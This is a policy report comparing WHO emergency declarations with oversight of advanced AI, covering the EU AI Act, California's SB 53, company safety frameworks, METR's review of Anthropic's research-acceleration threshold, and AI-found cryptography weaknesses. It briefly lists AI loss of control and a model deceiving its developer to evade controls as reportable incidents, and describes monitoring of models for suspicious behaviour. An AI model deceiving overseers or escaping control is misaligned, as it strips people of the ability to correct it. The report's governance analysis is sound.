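Steven Hoffman and Sarah Silverberg compared the timing of the responses to H1N1, West African Ebola and Zika. Slow political mobilisation caused almost twice as much delay as weak disease surveillance, according to York University, where Hoffman is a professor. Neither the severity of the disease nor the number of countries affected explained the differences. H1N1 was the mildest of the three but brought the fastest response, and it had reached three countries when the WHO declared an emergency, while Zika had reached 21.

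They also noticed that each declaration came within a few days of the first infections of US citizens, and suggested that such infections might be necessary for a global response. Three cases are too few to establish that, and other emergencies are evidence against it. The 2014 polio emergency concerned countries such as Pakistan, Syria and Cameroon. In 2026 Tedros mentioned an infected American in WHO's briefing of 20 May, but the declaration three days earlier did not mention one. Infections among Americans may still speed up a declaration by bringing money, diplomatic pressure and press coverage.

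*Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process* also reports significant delays in national responses in the WHO's African region in 2024, particularly between detecting an outbreak and starting to respond. Two countries did not take part, and the authors used national notification dates where local ones were missing. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* found that improvements in discovering and reporting outbreaks were slowing. The early gains may have come partly from digital surveillance, and further progress would need better local health systems, which cost more and take longer to build.

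Formal declarations can delay a response. *Early detection of cholera epidemics to support control in fragile states* found that in 29 of 67 outbreaks the response came late, about two weeks after the first patient's symptoms began. Fighting and remoteness explained some of these delays. In Iraq and South Sudan, health authorities had waited for laboratory confirmation so that they could declare an outbreak before responding in full. Those were national declarations, but an international one could cause the same delay if donors or ministries wait for it before starting to respond.

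### Does a declaration change what happens next?

A late declaration matters only if an earlier one would have changed something. Craig and colleagues write that PHEICs rapidly mobilise funding and international coordination, but they do not test this claim. The 2026 Ebola declaration shows why testing it is difficult. Three days after the declaration, Tedros announced another $3.4 million from the WHO's emergency fund, bringing the total to $3.9 million. Over roughly the same period, confirmed cases in the Congo rose from 8 to 51 and suspected cases from 246 to almost 600. The WHO could have provided the money because the outbreak was worsening, even without a declaration.

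More evidence exists on travel restrictions, though most of it shows how many governments imposed them, not why. Rhymer and Speare (2016), in *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, looked for the travel rules of all 196 states bound by the Regulations and found usable information on 187. Of these, 43 barred foreigners who had recently been in a badly affected country and another 15 imposed other substantial restrictions, so nearly a third of governments went well beyond the WHO's advice. The study compared rules with advice, so it cannot show how many governments would have done the same without a declaration.

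During COVID-19, 194 countries adopted some kind of border measure, compared with at most 25% of member states during H1N1 and West African Ebola, according to WHO figures cited in *Global coordination on cross-border travel and trade measures crucial to COVID-19 response*. The 25% figure is lower than Rhymer and Speare's total, probably because researchers count different kinds of restriction. All three emergencies involved a PHEIC, so the declaration alone cannot explain the difference. The speed and reach of the virus are more likely causes. *The adoption of international travel measures* adds that every WHO member state had some measure in place in the weeks after Tedros called COVID-19 a pandemic, when most also had infections at home.

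Governments may have ignored the advice partly because it was unclear. *An analysis of WHO's Temporary Recommendations on international travel and trade measures* (Worsnop et al., 2023) compared the recommendations from all seven emergencies up to that time. It found them so unclear and inconsistent that they were hard to interpret or to relate to states' duties under the Regulations. Clearer wording would help governments that want to comply and make it easier to show when others have not.

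But some governments understood the advice and rejected it. For *The need for a coordinated international pandemic response*, Eaton and Humphreys (2020) interviewed Seif Al-Abri, a senior health official in Oman. On 3 February 2020, four days after the COVID-19 declaration, he told a national committee that the WHO did not recommend travel restrictions. Half an hour after leaving the meeting, he learned that Oman would suspend flights to and from China.

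Polio provides better evidence that a declaration can change what governments do. Under the emergency, the WHO recommended that countries with the virus vaccinate international travellers. Between May 2014 and the end of 2016, the recommendations applied to five countries, and three of them, Pakistan, Afghanistan and Cameroon, gave the WHO evidence of substantial implementation. *Modeling the costs and benefits of temporary recommendations for poliovirus exporting countries* reports no known new outbreaks from virus exported by the five, whereas imported virus had regularly caused outbreaks in polio-free countries over the previous decade. The paper leaves open whether the recommendations helped, because polio was also becoming rarer and polio-free countries may have been maintaining immunity better.

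Researchers might get better evidence from outbreaks that were narrowly declared emergencies or narrowly missed being declared. They could compare dated records of pledges, staff deployments and border rules before and after each committee meeting. Even the Congolese outbreak of 2019 is an imperfect case. The committee declined to recommend a declaration in June and recommended one in July, but in between the virus reached the city of Goma, which would have alarmed donors anyway. With nine declarations in seventeen years, each in different circumstances, researchers are unlikely to estimate their effect precisely.

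### Would reforming the committee help?

Mullen and colleagues propose that the WHO write guidance on the three criteria with help from states and lawyers, and that committees report the evidence for each criterion. They also propose giving members legal training and adding lawyers to the committees, since no specialist in global health law had served on one by 2020. The guidance could settle some recurring disputes, such as whether a disease must already have crossed a border. They say the Regulations do not require this.

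Guidance precise enough to produce consistent advice may be wrong for the next disease. Even supporters of reform disagree about its content. Hemmat and colleagues suggest that a committee might check whether a virus has spread across countries or continents, which would bring back the requirement that Mullen and colleagues want to remove. *Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies*, drawing on the outbreak in West Africa, proposes making a country's need for outside help a primary condition. That would have favoured an earlier declaration for Guinea, but it could have made one harder in January 2020, because China had large resources. It seems safer for guidance to list relevant evidence and require reasons, without fixing thresholds.

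The 2024 amendments did not supply such guidance. Hemmat and colleagues warn that the amendments may add to the confusion, because a pandemic emergency requires actual or likely "wide geographical spread" while an ordinary PHEIC requires a risk of international spread. Committees now have to explain the boundary between the two.

Hemmat and colleagues note that outsiders still know little about how committees vote or resolve disagreements. If every committee published a vote count and the arguments on each side, as happened with mpox in July 2022, readers could tell a close decision from a clear one. Naming who voted which way would expose members to pressure from employers, companies and their own governments, which is a good reason to leave out names. A narrow majority might also give reluctant governments an excuse to do nothing, but this worry is less persuasive, because most governments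 did little in February 2020 even though the committee had been almost unanimous. Publishing the count and reasons without names would keep most of the benefit.

A standing committee would address the longest waits in the table if it could decide for itself when to meet. It could have taken up Ebola in the spring of 2014, or returned to the Congolese outbreak during the 177 days when nobody called the committee back. But it could not include specialists in every disease, and it might become slow or routinely cautious if it had to review every serious outbreak. Its members would also be easier to lobby, since companies and governments would know years in advance whom to approach. A small permanent core could bring in specialists for each event, although the core would still decide which events deserved attention.

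A deadline would be a simpler remedy. Once WHO staff rated an outbreak as a high risk to neighbouring countries, the Director-General could have two weeks to convene a committee or publish the reasons for not doing so. The same rule could apply to reconvening one after a refusal. Staff might delay the high rating to avoid triggering the deadline, so the WHO would also have to publish its risk assessments promptly. In 2014 officials made this choice in private emails, and the rule would have forced them to defend it publicly.

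Mullen and colleagues also want to limit committees to technical findings. They argue that the Regulations give committees no authority to consider political and social effects, and that the WHO should deal with the threat of travel bans separately. This would have prevented the confusion over the Congolese Ebola outbreak in June 2019.

But technical and political questions are hard to separate. Whether an outbreak needs a coordinated international response depends partly on what governments are willing and able to do. The committee must also advise on temporary recommendations, and it cannot sensibly recommend border measures without considering how they would affect trade and the movement of health workers. If members were forbidden to discuss those effects, they might just discuss them privately with the Director-General.

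It would be more practical for the committee to separate the two kinds of advice in its report than to ban one. The committee could first state whether the evidence met each criterion, then describe the likely consequences of declaring or waiting. Members would still know, as they did in 2009, what their finding on the criteria might set off. The Director-General would also have to publish how much the expected consequences influenced the final decision, or outsiders would be as unsure of the reasons as they were in 2019.

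## Who advises and who decides when an AI system may be dangerous?

The AI laws of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom do not let any official declare an AI emergency in the way the Director-General can declare a PHEIC. The EU comes closest, because its panel of independent scientists can alert the European Commission, which can restrict a model or have it withdrawn. In the United States, the companies that build the most capable models mostly decide for themselves whether those models have become dangerous. In November 2026 one of them, Anthropic, which held the evidence and applied the test itself, announced in a filing for investors that it had met one of its own safety thresholds.

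| Arrangement | Who assesses | Who decides | Duty to explain | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Scientific panel and AI Office | European Commission | Reasons go to the company | Demands for information, testing, restriction or withdrawal, fines |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | No one | Developer reports incidents in confidence | Fines for failing to report |
| US and UK government institutes | Institute staff, usually with the developer's consent | No one | None | Advice and published findings |
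| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Public reasons for releasing a model | More safeguards, or no release |
| Google DeepMind | Staff and internal councils | A corporate governance body | Limited | More safeguards, or no release |
| Anthropic | Internal experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Public risk report, with redactions | Company safety measures and outside review |

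### Qualified alerts in the EU

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, gives outside scientists a formal way to raise an alarm. The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to a scientific panel that advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 90, the panel may send the office a "qualified alert" if it has "reason to suspect" that a model either poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51 for a model with systemic risk, chiefly very high capabilities. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel* reproduces the article's wording.

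Suspicion is a low bar, but an alert also needs the support of a simple majority of the panel's members (Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*). If all 60 seats are filled, that means 31 people, about twice the size of a whole WHO Emergency Committee. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to process it, and must either start using its powers or close the alert (Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025)).

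The Director-General has no powers comparable to the Commission's, which increase in steps. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from the company. Under Article 92, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. Under Article 93, it can ask the company to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

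The panel also has two advantages over the Emergency Committee. It can raise a danger on its own initiative, whereas the committee has to wait for the Director-General to convene it. The Commission's officials face a deadline, while WHO officials had none when they put off asking for advice on Ebola in 2014.

But the Commission does not have to agree with the panel. Article 90 says that the Commission "may" use its powers. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163* says that alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but recitals only explain a law. The Commission must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, when it takes measures, but Article 90 does not require anyone to publish the alert. A majority of the panel could therefore warn about a model, and the public might never learn of the warning or why it was closed.

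The Act also has a gap for models that a company has not yet released. Article 2 exempts research and development on models before they reach the market. It is debatable how far this exemption covers a model that a company uses heavily to build its next one and may sell later. The panel is most likely to lack information about such models, although it can ask the Commission to request documents from companies on its behalf.

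Article 90 of the EU AI Act has applied only since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90*, so it has no record of use to compare with seventeen years of PHEIC declarations.

### Incident reports in California

California requires AI companies to report certain incidents but gives no official the job of deciding how dangerous those incidents are. Under SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, developers of the largest models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

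The law lists four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

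The first three require harm to have happened already, so only the fourth can work as a warning. Large developers must also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These summaries may give the state more notice, and they cover the kind of model that the EU's rules may miss.

Under California's SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can't order a company to stop using a model. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation such as failing to report. Companies' reports to the office are exempt from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the office must publish an annual summary that leaves out identifying details. SB 53 therefore resembles the notification duty in the International Health Regulations, but has no later stage in which someone decides what the notification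 means.

### Could any official declare an AI emergency?

The American and British governments each have an institute with the expertise to assess a dangerous model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the federal standards agency, and the UK AI Security Institute belongs to the science and technology department. Both were set up to test models largely by agreement with the companies. They can tell ministers or officials what they find, but they have no power to license models or declare an emergency.

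Governments could still use general emergency laws after a disaster. A US president can declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act, and British ministers can make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. If an AI system helped someone to start an epidemic, the US health secretary could declare a public health emergency under section 319. But these laws are better suited to dealing with damage than to acting on a warning, because they contain no test for deciding that a model is dangerous and do not require officials to consult anyone who understands AI.

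Without a designated official, companies decide whom to warn and when. In December 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses in cryptography before announcing them.

The Trump administration has so far preferred agreements with the industry. In September 2026 the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The same day, six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to make the framework binding (Open Magazine,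 *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

### Advisers inside the companies

The leading AI companies' written procedures resemble the WHO's in that specialists advise and a senior official decides, but everyone involved usually works for the company.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the advisory role to a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff, which reviews tests of a model's dangerous capabilities and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate can accept or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The company commits to publishing its reasons for releasing a model but not the group's advice, so outsiders can't tell whether the leadership followed it.

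Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) is less specific about who decides. Staff test models against "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Internal councils review the company's response. A model that has reached one of these levels will be made generally available only after a corporate governance body accepts the argument that it is safe. The framework also says the company aims to inform governments if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but Google DeepMind itself judges whether a model does.

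Anthropic's procedure is the most detailed of the three. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, internal experts draft a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy, "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company should do. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, only after approving the report. But the board and the trust must approve it themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors are creating similar risks anyway.

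At least 200 employees see the full report, and staff can complain anonymously if they think the company has broken the policy. These checks would make it hard to conceal that the public version was misleading. But neither the employees nor the trust decides whether a threshold has been met. The trust's independence also has limits. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, based on the company's stock market filing, that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

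### What counts as a dangerous acceleration?

The threshold that Anthropic met in November concerns AI systems that speed up AI research. The company fears that if models help to build better models, dangerous abilities, including help with making biological weapons, could arrive too quickly for anyone to prepare. The policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is for models to be able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has several parts:

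1. The company must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate. The comparison is with both the rate it would expect, and the fastest sustained rate it has seen, without significant help from AI.
2. It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
3. If the trend continues, it must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration.

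Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one. The policy gives the example of a year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years would give 9 × 9 = 81, so a company moving at double speed would achieve an 81-fold gain in one year. Doubling every researcher's output would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

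The words "or expect" mean that the test covers forecasts as well as measurements. The PHEIC definition likewise covers an event that could "potentially" need an international response. Benchmarks measure finished models, so they show faster progress only after the research behind it is over. A threshold based only on past results would therefore usually give a late warning.

### The METR assessment

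METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had criticised Anthropic's account of this risk before. In a May review, METR (2026) judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models, and METR thought the sample too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk.

The August report put the acceleration close to the threshold. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures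 in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 July | Date of the models that METR's review of the August risk report assesses |
| August | Anthropic reports acceleration of less than a factor of 2 |
| 12 August to 29 October | METR staff work at Anthropic |
| 26 October | Anthropic's first stock market filing warns that it may recognise an acceleration only afterwards |
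| 2 November | An amended filing says the company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment and a review of the August report |
| 9 November | Anthropic says its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not meet the threshold, but calls this uncertain |
| 10 November | A second amendment says the threshold has been met |
| 30 November | Anthropic says it has paused the general release of new advanced models |

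The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The best public evidence came from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for most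 of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

These figures fall on both sides of the threshold, so whether the company had reached it could depend on the choice of method. METR's staff could judge this better than outside readers because they had also seen the unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. By November, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra thought that the threshold "has already been crossed", judging by METR's report and Anthropic's policy, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

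### Who held the evidence?

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR's evaluators say it redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The evaluators could freely state their main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. They also published a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss.

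Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because if competitors learned how to speed up from a report warning of rapid AI progress, the report would add to the danger it described. But the same details are commercially valuable, so Anthropic would have wanted to hide them even if they posed no danger. Readers can't tell how much each reason mattered. In 2009 the WHO also had a respectable reason for keeping its advisers' names secret, and outsiders couldn't test it.

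The public at least had an independent group's assessment of what the hidden material implied, which the WHO's critics lacked in 2010. METR had also shown it was willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. But it investigated with Anthropic's permission, and the company could refuse access next time. Mowshowitz praised the company for allowing the investigation and suggested that Congress subpoena the full report. A subpoena would let elected officials examine the evidence without revealing it to competitors.

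### Who declared that the threshold had been met?

Anthropic made the declaration in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale. It said it had determined that the threshold was met "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. This is consistent with the statement about Claude Mythos 5.2 a day earlier, because a company can expect faster progress without thinking any existing model has caused it.

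Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. In the filing, the company did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Anthropic's redactions had also kept METR from publishing the forecasts, so readers knew the conclusion and the legal-sounding test behind it but could not check whether the conclusion met the test. A WHO declaration is easier to examine because the Director-General now usually publishes case counts and reasons with it.

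Securities law may explain why the statement appeared where it did. A company selling shares can face lawsuits if it misleads investors about a material risk, but no American safety law required Anthropic to announce that it had met its own threshold. Securities disclosure rules protect investors but don't ensure that safety officials, other governments or the public get the information they need.

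Anthropic also had a financial interest in both possible answers. A declaration could bring regulation or frighten customers, but it could equally impress investors, because it implied that the company's models were speeding up its own research. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected in September to letting the industry regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while winning the race it wanted to slow down. His argument does not show that the November determination was wrong, and METR's findings make it look reasonable, but no independent body had to confirm it.

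Anthropic held both the role that the WHO's system gives to the affected state and the one it gives to the Director-General. METR's role resembled an Emergency Committee's, but the policy did not require Anthropic to consult METR before making the determination.

### What followed from the declaration

Anthropic promises that, once the policy's threshold is met, it will keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour, including by its own models. It also promises ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and better internal efforts to defeat its own safeguards. Its risk reports must cover progress on these measures and go to at least one credible outside reviewer with no conflict of interest.

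The policy contains much stricter recommendations for the whole industry, including protection against theft by well-resourced states. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because a company that stopped alone might let less careful competitors take the lead. It promises to delay development as needed if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It has also made commitments meant to keep it in line with the recommendations when it is confident that rival developers are following them. In cases these promises don't cover, it says it would strongly consider a pause.

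Twenty days after the filing, the company went further than its plans required. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause does not stop the company from training new models or using them internally, which is where the acceleration happens, and the company can end it at any time.

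### Proposals for a power to block

Amodei wants governments to take over some of these decisions. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

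The plan would address the main weakness in the November case, since evaluators with employee-like access could give officials evidence that now stays inside the company. It would also give officials more power than the Director-General has, because they could stop an activity instead of advising others about it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge has some merit because large companies can afford audits and resident evaluators more easily than small ones, but an exemption for smaller developers would weaken it.

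Anthropic had earlier circulated a more cautious bill in Congress. Politico published the confidential draft in October, and The Next Web described it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said this provision was not worded precisely enough and that it would rewrite it.

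A judge would protect companies from officials who wanted to punish them for political reasons, and would have to explain the decision. But the government would need strong evidence before it could act, and the company would hold most of it. The government would also find it hard to show that a danger was "imminent". In November Anthropic's own determination relied on expectations about models that did not yet exist, and a court might well have found such a risk too distant. Officials would then have to wait until the danger was easier to prove, as some members of the COVID-19 committee wanted to do in January 2020.

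Congress could lower the standard or let an official act first and go to court afterwards. To safely give the final decision to a panel of outside evaluators, it would have to consider how the panel's members are appointed, as *Kennedy v. Braidwood* showed for health experts.

Britain's proposal is international but less specific. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use the country's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. If governments agreed to disclose incidents to each other, this would be similar to the notification duty in the International Health Regulations. The announcement does not propose an official who would decide whether an incident had become an international emergency.

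Neither Amodei's plan nor the leaked bill has such an official. Both concern whether a government may stop a company, which is a different power from publicly warning other countries without stopping anyone. For now, the nearest thing to an international warning system may be the incident hotline between the United States and China that Amodei says the White House has taken steps to establish. It would let the two governments alert each other, but it would not alert the rest of the world.

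## Which parts of the health model would work for AI?

With little change to the health model, a government could publish expert advice on AI along with any disagreement, make the experts disclose their interests, and give one named official the power to declare an emergency. It would have to adapt the rules on early declarations and expiry, which depend on how diseases spread and how governments report them. The evidence would be the hardest part to reproduce, because public laboratories and health ministries count cases of a disease, while AI companies hold most of the information about their newest models.

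Reviewers have made several of these points about health in print. Applying them to AI is this report's inference, except where a named author or organisation makes the argument.

Governments faced a real case in November and December 2026, when AI companies disclosed that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography. Experts assessed some of the findings in public, while companies and governments kept the details of the rest secret.

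### The lattice results, which anyone could check

Cryptography protects payments, messages and software updates with mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. A large quantum computer could solve the problems behind the most widely used systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore published "post-quantum" standards that rely on different mathematics. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

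Unreleased Anthropic models found a new quantum attack on lattice problems of this kind. On 16 November, the company shared it with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of mostly academics. The group launched after online speculation that AI had broken encryption (Otto, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, 2026). CIRG published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on 30 November, the day Anthropic released its papers.

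The attack works on lattices built from k components, each of size n. Its running time grows roughly as n^(c log n), where c depends on k. Cryptographers had expected the time to grow much faster, so increasing n adds less security than they had thought. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by increasing k. CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break the smallest versions. The best earlier attacks need far less computation and are already impractical.

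CIRG expected researchers to improve the attack soon. It still recommended that organisations keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they can support, and design systems that let them replace a scheme quickly. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, an article for the security firm Trail of Bits, Ryan (2026) also concluded that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography. On 3 December NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. NIST had a reason to defend standards it had chosen itself, but its conclusion is easier to trust because cryptographers outside government had already reached it and published their reasoning.

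### The findings that stayed secret

The withheld findings concern cryptography that people use now. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects sensitive US government networks, urged the operators of those networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. NSA (2026) attributed part of the urgency to discoveries that AI companies had disclosed, but did not name the companies or the affected algorithms.

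Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves three days later in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). Researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot measure how long the warning took, which they can do for most outbreaks.

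Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). But the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, so it is unclear how independent its judgement was.

| | Lattice results | Withheld findings |
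|---|---|---|
| What they affect | Long-term confidence in some new standards | Some cryptography now in use |
| Who assessed them | Anthropic, CIRG, NIST and other cryptographers | The two companies and the US and UK governments |
| Who decided what to publish | Anthropic | The companies, in consultation with the US government |
| Who gave advice | CIRG and NIST | The NSA, other US agencies and eight technology companies |
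| What outsiders could check | The mathematics and the reasons for the advice | The advice, but not the evidence for it |

No official had a specific power to declare an emergency over either set of findings, and none did. The US government's advice on the withheld findings resembled the WHO's temporary recommendations, but nobody published an expert assessment with it.

The secrecy caused confusion. When the NSA issued its warning, it was unclear whether the agency meant the lattice research that Anthropic had published two days before, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The day after the warning, Whitehouse told journalists that it was separate from Anthropic's research.

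Meanwhile, outsiders tried to work out which algorithms were weak. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collected their reactions. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer, inferred from the NSA's guidance that widely used 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had believed. He thought that RSA, an older system, might do as a stopgap. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Organisations that used RSA could not tell from these statements how quickly they had to replace it.

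There was still a good reason to withhold the methods. Publishing a virus's genetic sequence does not help the virus, but publishing an attack on cryptography that is in use could let criminals exploit it before banks and hospitals had replaced their systems. The NSA also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later.

The US government could have kept the method secret and still announced how many experts outside the companies had checked the findings, whether they agreed on the urgency, and what interests they had. The WHO's secrecy about its advisers had aroused similar suspicion in 2009.

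### Six features compared

Each feature of the health arrangement depended on particular conditions, and AI meets only some of them.

| Feature | What it depended on in health | Does AI meet the condition? | Basis for applying it to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named official declares | A legal power that other governments recognise | Possible within a country, but no treaty provides for it internationally | Inference |
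| Advice published with dissents | Evidence that is safe to publish | For some dangers | CIRG argues for sharing evidence; publishing dissents is an inference from health reviews |
| Disclosed interests | Enough experts without a large stake in the answer | Only partly, since many experts have ties to the companies | Inference from the Fineberg review |
| Declaration before the committee meets | The affected governments' agreement and a prompt meeting | A prompt meeting is possible, but requiring agreement could let companies cause delay | Inference |
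| Automatic expiry | Outside advice before each renewal | Yes, if a law requires it | Inference |
| Few costly consequences | Restraint by governments and businesses | Only partly, because markets react anyway | Inference |

### One official and a public explanation

Nearly every state accepts that only the Director-General can declare a PHEIC, so governments know whose decision it is. A national legislature could create a similar post for AI. Such a post might have helped in December 2026, when the US government's messages were hard to reconcile. On the day the NSA called for immediate acceleration, it joined two other federal bodies in saying that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

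Both messages could be right, because replacing cryptography takes years and has to begin well before an attack is practical. But *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how severe the threat was. A single official responsible for the warning could have explained both points in one statement.

That official could also delay a warning, as Chan did in 2014 by not convening a committee on Ebola. An AI panel would therefore need the power to start a review itself, as the EU's scientific panel can.

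Foreign governments might also doubt a national official's declaration, because it would be one government's account of a danger that companies in its own country had found. The NSA, for example, collects foreign intelligence as well as protecting American networks, so other governments have reason to wonder whether it discloses every weakness it could exploit. An international official would have less of a conflict of interest, but creating the post would require a treaty.

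Published advice would help outsiders judge any of these officials. In the mpox decision of July 2022, the WHO could publish both sides' arguments because doing so would not help the virus spread. CIRG was similarly free to publish arguments about the lattice results, but its assessment contains no vote count and mentions no disagreement. An official panel could easily include a vote count and describe any disagreement.

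CIRG also urged AI companies to be more open about what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack, and how much effort they had spent on each. Failed attacks, like negative tests in an outbreak, help experts judge how widespread a problem is.

If experts cannot publish their evidence, they can still publish their conclusion, how confident they are, and how many of them disagreed. METR partly did this in its assessment of Anthropic. A legislative committee with the right security clearance could read the unpublished evidence.

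### Experts with a stake in the answer

The Fineberg reviewers' recommendation that the WHO disclose experts' interests when it proposes to appoint them would transfer easily to AI.

CIRG already follows part of the health model by naming its 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity, and listing their affiliations. Four list commercial affiliations, with IBM, the investment firm a16z, and the cryptography companies QEDIT and Duality Technologies. But a full declaration of interests would also cover grants, consultancies and shares.

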